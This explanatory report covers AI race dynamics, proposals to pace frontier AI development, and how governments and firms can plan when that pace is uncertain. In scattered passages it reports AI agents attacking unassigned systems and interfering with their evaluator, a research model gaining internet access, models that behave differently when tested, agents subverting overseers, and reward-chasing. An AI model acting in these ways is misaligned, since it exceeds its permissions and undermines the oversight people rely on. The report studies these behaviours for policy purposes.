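*Racing to Ruin*, a 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two companies that each decide when to stop developing a technology for good. Continuing to develop it risks a disaster that ends all profits, but a company that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point, because each knows that the other will follow if it stops. If they find out slowly, racing forever can become stable, and a disaster is then certain to happen eventually.

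The outcome also depends on trust, because a company may suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, both companies race until disaster, and when it is high, rational companies almost always stop. At intermediate levels, stopping immediately and racing forever are both stable outcomes.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but they modeled information about how close rivals are, which gives a leader with a rival close behind a reason to cut corners. Knowing that a rival has stopped gives the leader a reason to stop too. Even so, Fudenberg and Koh found that faster detection can backfire at middling levels of trust, because it can tempt each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping itself.

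*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models companies that can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at its own steady speed, and a disaster can happen only while the best AI model is ahead of it. Suppose that racing raises both companies' profits by 20% a year, that safety research moves half as fast as racing companies, and that the risk is the same whenever AI models are ahead of safety research. If the companies keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 10% a year with no risk. Racing is better for both only if it adds less than a 10% chance of disaster a year.

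A company may want to race even if racing is riskier, because a company that races alone also takes customers from its rival. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable result at low risk and is not stable at high risk, while racing and pacing are both stable at intermediate risk. At intermediate risk, a forecaster could therefore know the technology, the profits and the danger exactly and still not know whether companies will race or pace. Fudenberg and Koh built the model for companies but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

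### What outsiders cannot see

Companies' unreleased models may be much stronger than the ones outsiders see. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some staff want to keep future models for internal use only, though Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Employees' impressions are a poor measure of the size of the gap, but METR also measured faster progress at Anthropic when it included unreleased models.

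Unreleased models also distort comparisons between rivals. Suppose the best public Chinese model is three months behind the best public American one. If American companies keep their models private for six months and Chinese companies for one, the true gap is eight months. If the delays are the other way round, Chinese companies are two months ahead. Each government has to guess which case is closer to the truth, and one that fears the worst may speed up AI development to catch up with a rival that is not actually ahead.

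Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain. When Fudenberg and Koh added a delay to their model between building a capability and revealing it, a longer delay let a company that abandoned restraint build a bigger lead before its rival could respond.

When METR published its assessment, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that outsiders and policymakers find it difficult to judge how fast AI research is going because most of it happens inside the leading companies, according to ETV Bharat. Anthropic's redactions still left much of the information about that pace unpublished. State programmes are even harder to judge, because a military or intelligence agency has no customers and can keep its models off public benchmarks.

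### The shocks of November 2026

Within twelve days in November 2026, Nvidia lost and regained its chief executive, and the American and Chinese presidents met without extending their trade truce. No one could have predicted these events from benchmark trends.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's CEO on 12 November. He had admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, a suspected Chinese spy. On 17 November the chairman of Nvidia's board indicated that the company did not intend to bring him back. President Trump publicly urged the board to reinstate him, and Vice President JD Vance also pressed its members. On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, according to Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*, which cites Reuters. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said in an interview quoted in Times Leader's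 *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

Nvidia's shares rose more than 31% that day to $165.05, from about $125.50, which was a little over half their October peak of $239.24. A lasting fall could have slowed AI development, since Nvidia invests in many of the companies that buy its chips. Huang's eleven-day absence probably had little effect on anyone's models. The political effects may last longer. The scandal had already influenced the timing of the rule on renting chips abroad, and GZERO Media expects Congress to add further controls to its annual defence bill. Investigations into the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips also continue, so Huang's return does not end the uncertainty.

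GZERO Media also reports that Trump learned in the autumn of 2025 of Huang's involvement with the alleged spy. If so, the White House knew for about a year of a risk to chip policy that forecasters could not have taken into account.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting. But Miller, in *The chip war's next battleground*, notes that it ended with no further extension of the Busan truce, a trade agreement that has steadied relations since October 2025. The two governments had already agreed in September to move the truce's end from 10 November to 10 January 2027, according to MercoPress' *Trump and Xi end the state visit with the trade truce extended* (2026), and China carried out its side on 9 November, as AsiaOne's *China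 extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports.

The truce between the US and China matters for AI because chipmaking tools contain rare earths, and China suspended export controls on these and other critical minerals as part of it. Supplies will probably continue if Trump and Xi extend the truce when they meet in Miami in December, but China could restrict exports again if it lapses. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new chip rules, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington will strain relations.

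Forecasters can allow for shocks in general. If there is a 10% chance each month of an event as disruptive as those in November, there is a 72% chance of at least one within a year. But they can't tell in advance whether a particular shock will speed AI up or slow it down.

### Slowing down on purpose

Companies might also choose to slow down, which extrapolating from past progress cannot account for. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Amodei thought that AI's growing role in building its own successors could speed up progress beyond people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed by an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems they had not been told to target and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them.

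Under the plan, each company would first give independent evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would take it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also backed the call. Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back what they developed. In that case, public models would improve more slowly while private ones improved at the same pace as before, and a forecaster who saw only the public models would think the whole field had slowed.

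Amodei believes an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. If time horizons double every 109 days, as METR estimates, a one-year delay would leave the best models' time horizon about a tenth as long as the trend predicts, and a two-year delay about a hundredth. A forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the companies do what they say.

AI companies have mostly not slowed down so far. METR's study, which covered the weeks before and after Amodei's essay, found Anthropic moving at about twice its earlier pace. OpenAI has paused some work unilaterally. Axios reported in August that the company was stopping some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI wrote in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it had also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained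 limited access to the internet. At METR's doubling time, losing eleven days leaves the time horizon about 7% shorter than it would have been, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in measuring it.

President Trump rejected the slowdown, and wrote before Xi's September visit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly as it is". The Chinese government did not welcome the idea either. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and protect American dominance. Alberto also mentions the suspicion that Amodei's essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. That motive is hard to rule out, but it would not explain why competitors joined in.

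Competition law is another obstacle to a joint slowdown, because it normally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they offer, and a limit on the pace of progress would do that. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported that month. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Other critics fear that government rules on pacing would protect the companies already in the lead.

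More than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools that pacing would require. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily.

### What an agreement would need

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and replied "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh's models show that goodwill alone isn't enough, because each company needs to know quickly whether the others have kept their word.

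Inspectors need to detect violations of a pause quickly because a violator's lead grows until they catch it. If the time horizon of AI models doubles every 3.6 months, a company that secretly continues development while its rivals pause will have models with a time horizon 3.2 times as long as theirs after six months. If inspectors catch it after one month, the ratio is only about 1.2. Inspectors would have to see unreleased models, training runs and the compute that companies use for experiments, because a company could stop releasing models and keep developing them in private.

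Such checking takes time. METR spent eleven weeks on Anthropic alone, even with the company's cooperation. Permanent evaluators would know the company better and could report faster, but they would need the right to publish their findings or pass them to someone who can compare companies.

The parties would also have to agree on what to limit. OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing, according to thezvi. But perplexity doesn't capture gains from the later stages of training, so a company could meet a perplexity limit and still improve its models. A limit on compute has a similar weakness, since better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

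Compliance with a slowdown is harder to check between states. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that Amodei recognises how hard it is to verify whether authoritarian governments comply. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. These conditions make the plan easier to defend in Washington but give China little reason to join.

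The US and Chinese governments took a small step in September, when they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks about AI's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, officials could use the channel to explain that it was not a deliberate attack. The investor Stephen Wu pointed out that the channel's usefulness depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In November, Xi again asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control, and Trump rejected worldwide regulation, according to Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026).

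### Could rivalry make progress more predictable?

If neither side will ever stop, a forecaster could ignore politics, assume that everyone is going as fast as possible, and extend the trend. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives this idea a theoretical basis. Normally, the possibility of a serious mistake is a reason to wait. In the paper's model, however, when the winner gains a large enough advantage, the fear of coming second removes the value of waiting, and rivals race however large the shared disaster would be.

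The time horizon has kept doubling since 2019, through changes of American president, a trade war and several rounds of chip controls. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, two months after Altman endorsed slowing down. The leading companies in the United States and China will probably keep developing AI through the next few months.

But a forecaster who knows that everyone will keep going still doesn't know how fast. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team always competes, but the winner's speed depends on how close its rival is. METR's estimates of the doubling time range from 89 to 196 days, depending on the period and tasks. Some competitors also go slower than they could. China's government has left about 600,000 Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong while it builds up its own chipmakers, and OpenAI paused its most advanced training without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

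The theory is also disputed. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that this view overestimates the benefits of winning and overlooks how one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on AI far beyond human ability. If they are right, both sides keep racing partly because each believes the other will never stop, and that belief could change.

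A serious accident is the most likely cause of such a change. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a higher risk of disaster can move competitors from racing to pacing, and governments that reject limits today might accept them after seeing real damage. Such an accident is more likely over the next several years than over the next few months, so the assumption that nobody will stop is more useful for forecasting the shorter period.

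## How can governments and firms plan when the pace cannot be forecast?

Planners who can't tell how fast AI will improve can prepare for several possible paces, or decide in advance what evidence will make them act. Either way, they have to notice a change soon after it happens, so many proposals from 2026 are about measuring the pace and publishing the results sooner.

### Several paths instead of one date

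Planners can use a set of scenarios to test how a policy would do in several possible futures. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four. In "Progress Stalls", AI in 2030 is about as good as it was in late 2025, so it can do many tasks that take people hours but needs detailed instructions and careful review. In "Progress Slows", it handles well-defined tasks that take hours or days. In "Progress Continues", it does many month-long professional tasks on a computer with only general direction. In "Progress Accelerates", it matches or surpasses people at mental work and revises its own plans. Hobbs and colleagues considered all four plausible and gave no probabilities. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions.

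The paper uses evidence up to October 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so its lowest scenario, in which progress stalls at about that level, is already out of date. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level. The assumed speed is also out of date, because Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated from METR's original estimate that time horizons double every seven months. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes in late 2025. At seven months per doubling, reaching a working month from there takes about five years, which fits "Progress Continues" in 2030. At the 131 days that METR found for models since 2023, it takes about three years, so AI would reach that scenario's level around the end of 2028, at least on tasks as tidy as METR's.

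The British government has had to redo its AI scenarios. Its Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, developed the first set in 2023. It chose five uncertain factors, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five most varied and informative. The office published these in April 2025, when they were already more than a year old, and replaced them 14 months later with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). AI progress doesn't stall in any of the new scenarios. Even in the two slowest, AI keeps getting more useful as people find new ways to build it into products.

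The new scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes. The scenarios have no probabilities, so a department that can afford only one policy learns which futures it would fail in, but not how likely those futures are. Firms can use the same method for hiring and training. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) combines the speed of AI's advance with how well prepared workers are, which gives employers four versions of 2030 to test their plans against.

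### Acting at a threshold

A company can also promise to take a certain step if its models reach a certain capability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends these "if-then commitments" because rules that come too early may be badly designed and obstruct progress, while waiting for mature research could take decades. Karnofsky wants companies to publish rough commitments, find out what is wrong with them and revise them often, as they do with their products.

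OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets safeguards for two levels of model capability. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so it must have safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development. In August 2026, early findings suggested that OpenAI's coming Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, this was one of two reasons the company paused some training for two weeks. The other was a security incident during testing that involved Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

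Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, a doubling of the earlier pace, shows how hard it is to base a promise on a measurement. In its securities filing of 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Yet Cotra, quoted by thezvi, had read METR's report as showing that the company had already crossed it.

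Both readings fit METR's estimate, which was 1.9 with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. If every such estimate has a range of the same relative width, a company that waits until the whole range is above 2 will act when the estimate reaches about 2.5, while one that acts as soon as the range touches 2 will act at about 1.4. A commitment that doesn't state how much doubt is acceptable leaves that choice to the company. If AI is speeding up its own development, the company may go from 1.4 to 2.5 while it collects more data.

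Acting on expectations avoids this delay, but outsiders can't check an expectation. A company under commercial pressure could decide that it expects nothing unusual. Outsiders also can't easily tell what will change when a threshold is crossed. Anthropic told investors in the same filing that Amodei's call to slow the field "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as thezvi notes. Anthropic did later postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026).

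Laws need thresholds that officials can check, and many use the amount of computing in a training run. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year, including some of the most capable, had used less. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, adds that the threshold also left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵. As algorithms improve, any fixed threshold will miss more models each year, so legislators would have to keep lowering it.

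A waiting period does not require measuring a model's capabilities. On 30 November Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Evaluators would get that time whether progress was fast or slow. But a fixed wait is too long for a harmless model and may be too short for a dangerous one, and a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors. OpenAI has admitted that its September pause made it less competitive.

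### Reporting more often

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises research on AI's abilities and risks for 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Its first edition came out in January 2025. By October its leaders had decided that a yearly report was too slow, and published the first of a series of shorter "Key Updates". In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that this was because AI had improved so much between January and August. The length of software tasks that the best models could complete in half of their attempts had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts, had risen from about 5% to 25%.

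If time horizons grow sevenfold a year, as METR's revised data suggest, a reader who relies on an annual report will underestimate the best models' horizon by a factor of up to seven just before the next edition. With quarterly updates the factor is at most 1.6, not counting growth while the authors are writing.

More frequent reports help less with tracking AI's effects on society. Bengio and colleagues note that productivity gains take time to appear and researchers then need time to collect the data, so a report with current test scores can still be a year behind on jobs. They also warn that some models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently, and more frequent reports would only repeat the misleading results sooner. Report writers also mostly have to wait for companies to publish.

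### Signs that AI is automating AI research

Planners would get earlier warning from inside the companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measures that would show how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still supervise it. Their main concern is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much supervision the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap, because agents produce more code than people can review, or narrow it, because agents leave detailed logs and researchers have more time to check them. Some of the measures are these:

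| Measure | What it would reveal | What a company would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | which work people still do, and how much of it is checking | records of how staff spend their days |
| Capital share | whether research money is moving from people to computing | spending on staff and on computing |
| Compute distribution | how much goes to experiments, training and safety work | how it divides its chips among uses |
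| AI in high-stakes decisions | whether people still make the choices that matter most | which decisions it lets AI make or shape |
| Subversion incidents | how often agents work against their overseers | its own security failures |
| Permission lists | what agents could do without asking | the access it gives them |

No single measure is enough. Chan and colleagues would be seriously concerned if AI made more of the important decisions while reviewers also found more defects in its work, though either change alone might be harmless. They suggest that companies report the most sensitive items, such as subversion incidents and the capital share, confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. Outsiders can already estimate headcount and some uses of compute.

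Companies have started to publish such figures. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's research staff now record 3.1 working days of agent effort for every eight hours of human work, whereas in June the agents' total was still below the humans'. OpenAI cautions that such figures are easy to measure but hard to interpret, because the tasks that AI can't do become the bottleneck. In September Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the outside evaluators the company has promised to admit will monitor such numbers.

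Outside evaluators need the right to examine evidence and to publish what they find. METR accepted Anthropic's redactions but kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could at least see where information was missing.

### Pretraining loss as a speedometer

The most specific proposal came from OpenAI in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asks companies to publish their models' pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity and is lower for better models. On OpenAI's own computer code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki says that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76, and he expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and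 0.68.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss on the published curve fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and under five months at the new one. Pachocki attributes most of the change to earlier research and spending on compute, and a smaller part to automation.

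Pachocki wants companies to agree on a level of loss that none will cross until they can understand and monitor AI better in some specific way, for instance with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Such a limit would not need a forecast, because it would take effect whenever a company reached it, whether in five months or three years. But it would give no warning of what lies beyond it, and Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear at a loss of 0.70. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* likewise reports that researchers understand well how pretraining improves with scale but have struggled to predict scores on particular tests.

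Companies would have to show competitors how good their underlying models are. Microsoft did so within days, reporting 0.819 for its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's own test. The two numbers are comparable only because OpenAI shared its data and both companies cut text into the same pieces. Anthropic's chief science officer published its curve on 4 December but argued against relying on loss alone (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The reason is that loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's capabilities index:

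| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. It would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic has also raised the problem that companies could spend the pause finding better ways to train, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Kaplan would combine capability tests with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, resident auditors and a delay before companies use new models internally. This combination is harder to cheat, but also harder for rivals to agree on. The simpler limits that OpenAI's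 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November did not include a number, a deadline or an arbiter, according to Infobae.

### What pays off at any speed

Some preparations are worth making in every scenario. The Government Office for Science finds that cyberattacks using AI could do serious harm even without dramatic improvements in the models, and that machines will increasingly do routine work even where few people lose their jobs. A hospital benefits in every scenario if it repairs its software faster and keeps tested backups. A firm also benefits if its staff know how to work with AI, and it has less reason to delay its own inventions until suppliers show what their next model can do. Training in one tool dates quickly, though, so courses in judging and correcting AI's work are a safer choice.

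The capacity to respond is hard to build quickly. A government needs people who can understand an evaluator's report, the legal power to demand records, and agreement on who decides in an emergency. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call this kind of resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. CFG's *The future of AI* uses five scenarios, from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion, to look for policies that would work in all of them.

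Preparing for fast AI progress costs money, and that progress may not come. Suppose a hospital can spend £2 million on defences against much stronger cyberattacks. If such attacks arrive, it loses £20 million without the defences and £5 million with them. The defences would then save £15 million, so they are worth buying if the chance of such attacks is above 2 in 15, or about 13%. If the defences also prevent £1 million of ordinary breakdowns whatever the pace of AI progress, the break-even chance falls to about 7%. The managers can then decide without predicting when the attacks will arrive, as long as they can judge whether the chance is above or below 7%.

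Preparation is much riskier when it is large and hard to reverse. OpenAI has signed four computing contracts worth about $710 billion over several years, 14 times its current annual revenue. Infobae reported that shares in its suppliers Oracle and CoreWeave fell by 9.4% and 12% on 4 December, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown since September and was almost 20% below the company's target for the quarter. OpenAI did not confirm the report and replied that its sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter. If Naam is right that AI's reliability on real work is improving far more slowly than the benchmarks suggest, other firms that bought computing for the fast scenario will face the same problem. Shorter contracts would limit the losses, but suppliers charge more for them, and a firm that waits may find the chips already sold.
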